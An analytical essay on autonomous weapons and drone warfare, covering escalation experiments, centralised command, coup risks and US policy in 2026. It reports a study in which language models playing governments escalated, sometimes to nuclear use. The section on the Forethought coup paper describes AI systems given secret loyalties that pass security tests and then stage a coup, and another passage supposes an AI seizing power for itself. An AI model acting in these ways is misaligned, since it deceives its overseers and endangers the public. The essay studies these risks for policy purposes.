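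Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used this contrast to introduce an experiment. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan an American response to a crisis between two invented countries. Katunia had just shot down an American reconnaissance plane in the airspace of its neighbour Dakastan, a US ally. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a similar plane whose crew of four had all died. The rest of the scenario was the same for every team.

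None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes on Katunia, and two of them also wanted to send troops across the border to recover the bodies. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

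Seven teams is a small sample. If three of them were going to recommend strikes whatever the type of plane, chance would have produced this exact split once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers, giving them a similar scenario and five possible responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued.

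Other evidence is harder to classify. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, President Donald Trump ordered a strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due and approved a cyberattack instead. The Forge's essay counts this as escalation, because Iran had provoked a stronger response than it expected. Lin-Greenberg counts it as restraint, because the United States killed nobody. Both descriptions are fair, but Lin-Greenberg's is more relevant to the risk of a wider war.

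Milder responses could still add up to more risk if incidents became much more common. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more likely to shoot down drones. According to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he argues in a later book that states are more willing to use drones in disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose them. Suppose that losing a drone is one-fifth as likely to lead to serious fighting as losing a crewed plane. Drones would then reduce the overall danger unless they caused more than five times as many incidents. Nobody has good figures for either number, so although the experiments show that losing a drone is less likely to cause escalation, they don't show that drones reduce the overall danger.

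The games also involved remotely piloted drones, and players responded to losing one. The absence of a pilot on board gives only the government that owns the drone a reason for restraint. If an autonomous weapon sinks a crewed ship by mistake, the other side is in the position of the three teams that wanted to strike back. Lin-Greenberg's results are more reassuring about two swarms that destroy each other over an empty sea, because each side would have lost only machines and its leaders would have some reason not to escalate further.

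### Drones that search for nuclear missiles

Even an unarmed drone can cause alarm if it is looking for a rival's nuclear weapons. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how swarms might search for mobile missile launchers and missile submarines, disable air defences or interfere with warning systems. A state that feared losing its missiles this way might use them while it still could, even if the swarm belonged to a conventional campaign and its commanders did not intend a nuclear first strike.

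Johnson acknowledges that experts disagree about whether this would work, and some, like Horowitz, doubt that drones could find submarines reliably. But an attacker would not have to watch a whole ocean. It might wait for submarines at the narrow passages they use to leave port, or spread its sensors fairly evenly across a search area.

Johnson argues that perceived danger to submarines matters as much as real danger. A government that believes its submarines are in danger may feel pressure to strike first even if they are safe. Central control does not reassure a rival in this case, because the rival fears that somebody in authority ordered the search for its submarines, and a reputation for obeying orders makes that seem more likely.

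Leaders can at least forbid such missions. Harvard's Belfer Center expects senior American policymakers to limit the use of autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see clearly how advanced AI models reach their decisions. This forecast covers one government in one situation, but it describes the kind of restraint that central control makes possible. A government could order its swarms to stay away from a rival's missile bases and submarine ports, and the rival could use its own sensors to check whether they did.

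### Machines that advise leaders

Leaders may also ask AI for advice about whether to escalate. In a study described in Discover magazine, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had commercial language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, play the governments of imaginary countries. All the models they tested escalated to some extent, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons in the simulation.

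Those models are several generations old, and no one has established what caused the escalation. A model's aggressiveness can change with the set-up of a game, such as whether researchers ask it to simulate a discussion among the players or only to name a team's actions. In September 2026 an article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, called for controlled experiments to replace what it described as anecdotes. The games are relevant to what might happen if a president relied on a chatbot in a crisis, but they are not evidence about a drone's targeting software, which identifies objects and does not weigh foreign policy.

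### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 so that their leaders could explain themselves to each other before acting on a misunderstanding. A hotline could help in the hours after a clash between swarms, when each government is deciding whether the other meant to attack, though it would be useless in the first seconds.

A hotline between rival militaries helps only if both sides answer it, and a government that hopes to gain from its rival's uncertainty has little reason to do so. According to Bresnick, China cut off several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The next year it did not take calls from the American defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. American officials think that China deliberately combines risky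 manoeuvres with silence to pressure American forces to change their behaviour.

Rules for encounters can work without the two sides talking at the time. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar *autonomous incidents agreement* for uncrewed ships and aircraft. States would agree on how these should behave when they met, which would reduce doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did.

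An agreement to keep drones at least five kilometres from ships would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, because anyone with a radar can see whether a drone came too close. It would do more to prevent accidents than deliberate attacks, since a government planning a surprise attack would obey the rule until it attacked.

CNAS (2024), the Washington institute that published Scharre's study of operational risk, proposed confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems to avoid dangerous incidents between the United States and China. It argued that starting with just two countries would make agreement easier, but also suggested that like-minded states could adopt common rules and influence others.

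CNAS and the Hoover Institution also ran a tabletop game on the subject. Breaking Defense reported that the expert players unexpectedly concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Such rules can help a navy that adopts them alone, whereas slowing down alone in the race for speed puts a navy at a disadvantage. A navy that programs its drones to keep their distance has fewer collisions whatever its rival does, although it may give up some close surveillance.

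The newest arrangement came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government confirmed the same channel for "AI incidents". Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). At the summit, Xi called for AI development to stay "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

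Neither government's announcement mentions weapons. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had other dangers in mind, such as an AI program that breaks into computers in the other country or accidentally shuts down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Another, the consultant Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

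EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still due that month, and that public statements did not explain who would staff the two governments' alert channel or what would follow an alert. The governments could extend the channel to drones and warships, but armed forces are likely to be more secretive about their failures than companies are.

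The other side must also believe the messages sent over any such channel. A government can easily claim that an attack was a malfunction, and one that had ordered the attack might do so to gain time. The claim is easier to believe if the government does something an attacker would not, such as recalling every armed drone in the area while its rival watches on radar. Centralised control helps here because only a headquarters that can reach its whole force can recall it. If jamming has cut its links to the drones, the rival will have to decide whether to believe the message while they are still overhead.

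## Whether centralised control prevents misuse

A headquarters that can recall every drone in its force can also stop a rogue officer from launching one. But anyone who takes over the headquarters gains the same control, and a government that wants to use the drones unlawfully already has it. Misuse comes in four kinds, and central control affects each differently. Subordinates may use weapons without permission, outsiders may seize them, leaders may give unlawful orders, and groups with no central command may acquire their own.

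### Use without permission

Central control is most effective at preventing misuse by disobedient subordinates. Suppose a captain has 40 loitering munitions and wants to avenge a friend by attacking a village. The captain can ignore a regulation, but headquarters can make the attack much harder with release codes, logs and a required second approval.

A release code for a munition works like the coded locks on nuclear weapons, except that it can also limit where and when the munition is used. Headquarters writes an order stating which munitions may fly, over what area and until what hour, and signs it with a secret digital key. Each munition can check the signature but can't produce one. If a captain alters the area or the hour, the signature no longer matches and the munition stays inert. A stolen munition also stays inert unless the thieves can replace its electronics. The PIN on Ukraine's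 VGI-9 guidance system gives less protection, because a crew that wants to misuse the drone already knows the code.

A log records every order, approval and launch. Each entry includes a short code, called a hash, computed from the previous entry. Altmann and Sauer's glass box would use the same kind of code. Nobody can delete a launch from the middle of the log without invalidating every later entry. The captain could still rewrite the whole log, so an office outside the captain's chain of command must hold a copy. The log does not stop an attack, and it deters only people who expect someone to read it and punish them.

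How much a second approval reduces misuse depends on who gives it. Suppose one officer in 100 would misuse a munition. If every launch needs two officers, and their intentions are unrelated, the chance that both would misuse it is 1 in 10,000. But if each officer is reachable 90 percent of the time, both are reachable only 81 percent of the time, so nearly one lawful launch in five has to wait. An army can instead name three officers and accept approval from any two. At least two are then reachable about 97 percent of the time, while the chance that at least two would misuse the weapon rises only to about 3 in 10,000. The risk of misuse is much higher than these figures suggest if the second officer owes a promotion to the first, or shares a motive with the first, such as the death of a mutual friend.

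These measures do little to stop a captain who already has permission to use the weapons from misusing them. A signed order can confine the munitions to one valley until noon, but the captain can still attack a village in that valley before then.

### Seizure by outsiders

Someone who breaks into the headquarters of an automated force may gain control of the whole force, whereas stealing a rifle gains them only one weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that cyber-attacks would be especially attractive to a country's enemies because attackers could take over its weapons as well as disable them.

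The intruder may be someone who already has access. The same paper mentions people at the companies that build military systems, and insiders who insert their own instructions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, also distinguishes people with privileged access from people with rogue access. Guards at the gate can't stop an engineer who maintains the command software and is allowed in the building.

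Suppose an army can run its drones from ten small command posts, each with a 5 percent chance of a break-in every year, or from one well-guarded centre with a 1 percent chance. With ten posts, intruders have about a 40 percent chance of getting into at least one each year, and the army loses control of an average of 5 percent of its drones a year. With one centre, the average loss is 1 percent. But a break-in at the centre, expected about once a century, gives the intruder every drone. Ten independent posts would practically never all fall in the same year. If they all ran the same software, though, one weakness could open all ten, removing the main advantage of having separate posts.

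An army can reduce the danger from an intruder at the control centre by making orders to attack harder to issue than orders to stop. The centre could halt every drone on its own, but release munitions only in small batches, each of which would also need a code from a separate post. An intruder at the centre could then disable the army's drones but not attack with them. Losing the use of the drones is usually less harmful than having them misused, though not for a country whose enemy is about to invade.

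### Orders that people can refuse

Release codes don't protect against a leader who orders something unlawful, because the leader controls the codes. The traditional obstacle is that other people have to carry out the order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could weaken people's influence over their own institutions, describes two resulting checks. A government can't do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits soldiers and police, since its forces could overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Similarly, Paine writes in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by doing nothing when an uprising begins.

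On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and bring out the people inside, but that he had not obeyed. Yoon disputed his account. That night, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and found that parliament had been able to act quickly partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders only passively.

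However, refusing orders often fails to prevent atrocities. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, some American soldiers refused to shoot, but others murdered hundreds of villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to help villagers and challenged the orders of the lieutenant on the ground. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the massacre would have been worse without him, and raises the question of whether a drone could do what he did. A drone might record the killing and alert headquarters, but the alert would not protect the villagers if headquarters had ordered the killing.

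Automation could remove many of the people who could refuse orders. In an interview with Rodriguez about military AI, Scharre said that armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions mainly because one commander cannot give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. The officers in each layer pass orders down, but they can also question or delay them. If AI lets one commander coordinate 10,000 machines, the army no longer needs those officers to pass on orders, and removing them also removes their chance to object.

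A regime's need for people willing to carry out its orders is a check on misuse, but that check weakens well before machines replace everyone. In 2016 Roff, a scholar of military ethics, urged people debating autonomous weapons to consider their use at home as well as abroad. One reader replied that even riot-control robots under human supervision would shrink the loyal force a regime needs. Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 police to clear the streets of a capital, but only one in 20, or 500, would fire on a crowd. If one operator can supervise 50 robots, 200 operators can replace all 10,000 police, and the 500 willing officers are more than enough. The reader also noted that superiors could use digital records to watch operators more closely. A ruler could therefore identify operators who hesitate from the same logs that a lawful headquarters would use to catch a rogue captain.

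Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that one person could command an army of 10 million drones without soldiers who might question an unlawful order, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he sees legitimate uses for autonomous weapons in defending democracies, and worries mainly that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

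Supporters of automation can answer that machines don't kill villagers out of rage, and that engineers could program them to refuse unlawful orders. Under a government that wants to obey the law, such a machine might well have behaved better at My Lai than most of the soldiers did. But a ruler who controls the software can remove that safeguard from every machine with one update, whereas persuading 10,000 soldiers to commit a crime takes longer, and some of them may warn the public.

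### The Forethought paper on coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the argument furthest in *AI-enabled coups*, which Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published in April 2025. They focus mostly on AI systems that are more capable than people across a broad range of work, and argue that a very small group or even one person could use such systems to seize power, including in an established democracy.

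"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader, and so no longer need human support. The people who build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and then carry out a coup once deployed. Or a few officials or company executives could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyber-attack or weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step. Centralised control bears most directly on the first danger, because a force in which every weapon obeys one headquarters already has the structure that such a leader would need.

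Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to bar their systems from assisting a coup, audit them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three firms each supply a third of an army's drones, someone who hides an instruction in one firm's software gains control of only a third of the drones, and the rest can resist. Several suppliers don't protect against a president who lawfully commands all the drones, so they also propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

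One objection is that plotters could not trust the machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it can only simulate loyalty, honour or sacrifice, and may act against the regime. A reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued similarly that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, with few people available to keep it in check, so a system with its own aims might take power for itself. Both arguments give a careful plotter reason to hesitate, but a reckless one may go ahead anyway, and a coup that ends with the machines out of control would be no better for everyone else. Plotters using simpler weapons would also need them only to obey for a few days, not to be loyal.

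Spreading control more widely could also create risks. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that Anthropic's written principles for its AI models focus on the risks of centralised power and largely dismiss those of decentralisation and of states too weak to act. Sharing the most capable systems would leave each additional holder better placed to resist a coup, but that holder might leak or misuse them. A leader could cite the danger of a coup to justify filling oversight posts with allies.

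No one has yet staged a coup of this kind, and current forces still depend heavily on people. Most of Ukraine's attack drones each need a pilot, so the country has trained thousands of pilots, any of whom could refuse an order. The paper's warning applies to forces that can fight with few people, and armies would have to automate much more of their work to do that.

### The Party and its army

China's army serves the Communist Party, which has held since Mao Zedong's time that "the Party commands the gun". Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces. Military units have Party committees, and political commissars share authority with commanders. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, a study of political officers in dictatorships, argues that these officers are especially effective at preventing coup attempts because they can notice disloyalty while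 a plot is still forming. Separate security forces are better at defeating a coup but worse at detecting a plot.

The same arrangement helps the Party enforce orders that soldiers think are wrong. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. A court-martial sentenced him to five years in prison, and his army entered the city under another commander. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more. Xu's refusal did very little to prevent the killing, because the Party could replace him and enough others obeyed.

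The Chinese Communist Party still does not trust all its generals. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general. Nouwens (2025) suggests in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption continues among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal people. Chinese military researchers see such a system as important but a long way off.

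Automated command would create a new problem of trust, because a commissar cannot judge a neural network's loyalty by talking to it. Nouwens lists political risk among the main obstacles, along with bias, unreliability and a lack of trustworthy data. In *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found similar doubts in 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed barriers to military AI. Many of the writers feared that systems that were not trustworthy enough might kill civilians or attack friendly troops. They also questioned whether the army could protect its networks and keep its communications working in an intense war, and an automated force that takes its orders from one centre would depend heavily on both.

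Bresnick warns that the Chinese experts who wrote the articles may not know about the newest systems, and that censorship may have shaped what they published. Openly criticising the army can also damage an expert's career, so the articles probably understate their doubts. The articles do not show that the leadership shares those doubts.

### Groups that answer to no headquarters

A headquarters can lock only the weapons it owns. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because they need rare materials and large industrial plants, but small drones use motors, batteries, cameras and computers that companies sell to hobbyists, farmers and film crews. Much image-recognition software is free. Unlike a captured missile, working targeting software can be copied, so a militia that obtains it can install it on every suitable drone it can get.

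Governments also help the weapons spread. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) reported that China led the world in exports of one class of large, long-endurance drone, and that a Chinese state company had opened factories for one model in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones in the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous, although an advertisement is weak evidence of what a drone can do. Kania argued that Chinese arms sales were speeding the spread of such capabilities to non-state groups.

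Armed groups used drones heavily in 2025, but mostly with people steering them. In August, a drone attack on a police helicopter in Antioquia, Colombia, killed at least 12 officers, and the government blamed dissidents from the FARC guerrilla movement. In October, attackers in Tijuana, Mexico, used drones to drop explosives on a state prosecutor's building. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, has dropped explosives from commercial drones on army positions in Mali and Burkina Faso. These attacks required a pilot who could see the target but no software to select it.

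Long-range attacks involve more automation. In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan for several days, and Sudan's army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it was fighting. In September the Houthi movement launched a drone from Yemen that hit an airport in southern Israel, well over 1,000 kilometres away. Drones of this kind typically navigate by themselves to coordinates that a person enters before launch, so they are closer to a cruise missile than to a munition that searches for tanks.

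A frequently cited case from Libya is weaker evidence than it seems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as one of the first documented uses of weapons that made targeting decisions without direct human control. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces of the UN-recognised government had used munitions able to attack without a data link against a rival commander's retreating troops in 2020. The experts did not establish that any of these munitions had chosen a target by itself, and the force that used them was fighting for a government.

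Armed groups have had less need for autonomy than the armies in Ukraine. A drone flown by a pilot over a video link works well against a police force with few jammers, and one that trails a fibre-optic cable can resist jamming without targeting software. If governments buy more jammers, some groups will have the same reason to automate that Ukraine and Russia had. Central control could then keep locked munitions from working after a theft and help protect an army's own software, but it would not stop a group from using a drone it had assembled from commercial parts.

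### Dividing the authority

Supporters of central control can reply that senior authority need not belong to one person. A separate agency could hold the release codes, much as a separate Soviet organisation once held the nuclear warheads. The agency could release the codes only after military lawyers agreed that the type of target was lawful. Auditors who report to the legislature could keep the second copy of the log, and the legislature could set limits that the defence ministry cannot change.

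*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a limit of this kind. Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon used lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for operational commanders. Suppliers would also have to document their tests, training data and known failures before winning a contract. The group's main concern is that people will approve attacks without thinking. The proposal's legal force matters more for preventing misuse, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a law passed by Congress.

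A minimum of five seconds per approval is still very short. One willing operator could approve 720 attacks an hour, and a commander could waive even the minimum. The law would make it harder to remove people altogether, but it would not ensure that there were enough of them, or that they were independent enough, to refuse.

Divided authority also fails if one person can appoint everybody who shares it. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the American army and air force, and said he wanted lawyers who did not try to be "roadblocks". If a president can replace the head of the code agency, the lawyers and the auditors in a week, dividing authority among them delays the president by only a week. Authority stays divided for longer if some of these officials serve fixed terms or answer to parliament or the courts.

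Most armies could not divide authority over every shot, just as headquarters cannot approve every shot, because combat can leave only seconds to decide. Dividing authority over the use of autonomous weapons at home would be more practical, since a government that wants to put down a protest usually has more than a few seconds. Munitions could stay inert inside the country's borders unless parliament or a court supplied a second code. A country that expects an invasion would need an exception so that its army could fight on its own territory, but a leader planning a coup might exploit the exception by claiming that an invasion had begun.

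In South Korea, parliament's vote mattered because soldiers did not drag the lawmakers out before the vote. With an automated force, a vote could have the same effect only if the machines depended on something parliament controlled, such as a release code that expired every month unless lawmakers renewed it. A president might order engineers to remove that requirement, so parliament would need its own inspectors with access to the software.

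## Whether states keep the control they promise

A government can loosen its control over weapons in three ways. It can change its stated policy, by rewriting a doctrine or dropping a phrase from its speeches. It can change its permissions, by letting an officer or a program do something that used to need approval. It can also field a weapon that leaves people less to decide. Armed forces often announce plans that they never carry out, so fielding such a weapon is much stronger evidence of loosened control than a change in stated policy.

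If Altmann and Sauer are right about competition, states' words, permissions and equipment should all drift towards less control as rivals advance. If Horowitz is right that armed forces distrust weapons that might fail, permissions and equipment should lag well behind the words. The United States is the best test because it publishes more of its rules than its rivals do, and because Robert Work said publicly in 2016 that a less cautious rival might lead it to reconsider.

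### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Department of Defense has kept that wording since 2012 without defining what level is appropriate. The directive is more specific about time and area. A weapon must finish its attack within the limits its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator.

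The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the phrase was left out intentionally. In his account, human judgement means an informed decision by an accountable person before anyone uses force. He imagines a commander authorising an uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. The aircraft then fires as soon as it identifies one. If ten such aircraft shot at 40 bombers, a human in the loop would have to give 40 approvals, but the commander's single order could satisfy the directive.

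The United States has promised less than some of its officials suggest. Horowitz notes that senior defence leaders sometimes cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist, and that the government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because many guided weapons already in service would not meet that standard. It has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but for all other weapons it has promised judgement, testing and review.

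The review is the most demanding part. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or targets requires a new review, so a drone approved to hunt tanks by itself would probably need both approvals again if engineers retrained it to hunt boats.

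Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed craft don't need it either, provided they attack only objects. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive most of the requirements, though not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Officials could therefore loosen control in wartime without rewriting the directive.

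Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review in its first seven years. When campaigners asked about this in 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the reviews were secret.

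Horowitz offers another explanation for the restraint of those years. Many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and fear of bureaucratic obstacles held development back. This complicates his own view that militaries are cautious out of self-interest, because some of the restraint may have come from a misunderstanding, which he wants the Pentagon to correct.

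The US directive on autonomous weapons barely changed for a decade. Its 2017 changes were administrative and updated titles and references, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The Pentagon's announcement of the 2023 revision, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the directive's core as unchanged. The revision did add an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed craft. That is a small loosening for a period in which China and Russia were both investing heavily in military AI, and it counts against the idea that competition quickly weakens rules.

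But the directive mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that separate rules on the use of force, written by lawyers and based on the law of war, keep people involved in battlefield decisions. A defence secretary could therefore weaken restraint by loosening those rules without changing Directive 3000.09. Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Schneider raised a similar worry, and Horowitz answered that it concerned whether the Pentagon follows the law, not AI. That is true, but a promise of human control provides less restraint if the people in control have fewer limits.

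### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose AI tools it used on classified networks, including for operations in Iran. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force and that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons". It also refused to loosen its restrictions on surveillance. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and faced a government blacklist. By October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

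The dispute was about weapons that nobody seems to have ordered. Horowitz told Schneider that, from what he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to get Anthropic to develop autonomous weapons that run on large language models. He agreed with the company that such models were not ready, and doubted that a weapon using them would pass the Pentagon's review. An effective autonomous weapon generally works without a data link, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre cannot guide it. Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle.

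If Horowitz is right, the dispute is better evidence about who may set limits on autonomous weapons than about whether the Pentagon was about to hand decisions to unreliable machines. Anthropic wanted a person to make the final decision to use force. That is stricter than anything in the government's own Directive 3000.09, and the government would not let a supplier go beyond its rules. Competition with China may have made officials less patient with the company, but a government without rivals might also have refused to share its authority.

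### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The revised targeting doctrine matches Work's remark most closely. It describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it, and cites adversaries' advances in AI as one reason American forces may need "completely autonomous systems". A decade earlier, Work had described such systems as something a rival might force on the United States. In 2026 they became part of official thinking about future war, though only as a possibility.

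The doctrine also contains cautions that suggest it was not written to remove people. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, so they were probably not just a reaction to the politics of 2026.

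A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but did not define "critical". The official also said that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automation, since the Phalanx has been able to select and strike targets by itself for more than 40 years. The statement may still be fairly accurate about how newer software is currently used.

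Targeting doctrine covers how staffs find, choose and prioritise targets, and much of this work happens long before a weapon is launched. Horowitz expects caution to be weakest here. He told Schneider that he worries less about a rogue drone swarm than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its advice too much. He said the procedures, training and incentives that restrain troops in the field don't necessarily apply to those leaders. Directive 3000.09 would not help much either, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. It requires no senior review of a program that recommends a hundred targets to a general, even if the general approves them all.

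The Pentagon also did not announce the change. The public learned of the April revision in June because Bloomberg had seen the document. The most recent public edition dated from 2018, which made it hard to hold the government to its current rules.

### The presidential memorandum of June

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security that replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the order as putting speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance. Trump justified it partly by claiming that rivals were using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

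The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum does not authorise any new kind of weapon or remove a person from any decision. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. But it never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it provides for a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

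The policy's clearest change in permissions affects suppliers. No company may have the ability to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year.

This rule has a good military reason, because a firm that could switch off an army's software in wartime would have a veto over its commanders, and an intruder at the firm might use it. The rule therefore strengthens centralised control, but it also takes leverage from the firm, one of the few parties outside the chain of command that could refuse to take part in misuse. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

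### What a Senate committee proposed

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would put parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements meant to make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

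The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would address one weakness of safety estimates for these weapons, because rare faults may show up as near misses across many units before one of them kills somebody. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but leaves out a separate proposal to ban it from nuclear targeting.

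These provisions are evidence against the claim that control erodes, because Republicans accepted a text that largely followed a Democratic bill while the US was competing with China. But the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also made the operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had requested a two-thirds cut to that office's budget, which could leave it with too few staff to do the testing the law requires.

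If Congress adopted the intervention rule as the committee wrote it, some weapons that the directive now allows might become illegal. Horowitz describes a possible air-to-air missile that would use computer vision to find its target where communications have failed. Nobody could overrule it after launch. Under the directive, the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to launch could be enough to allow its use. The committee's text seems to require a way to stop the attack, unless lawyers decided that an automatic cut-out would qualify.

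By early December there was no public sign that any of this had become law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, written in the autumn, noted that another provision, which would create a command for robotic systems, was only in the Senate's version of the draft. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so a provision drafted by only one of them can easily be dropped.

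### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon planned its own command without waiting for Congress. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and with what he called "service-like authorities". Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants it to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces because the purchasing system can't keep up with the pace of war. Earlier that year he had told a House committee to expect only a "sub-unified command", a lower-ranking body.

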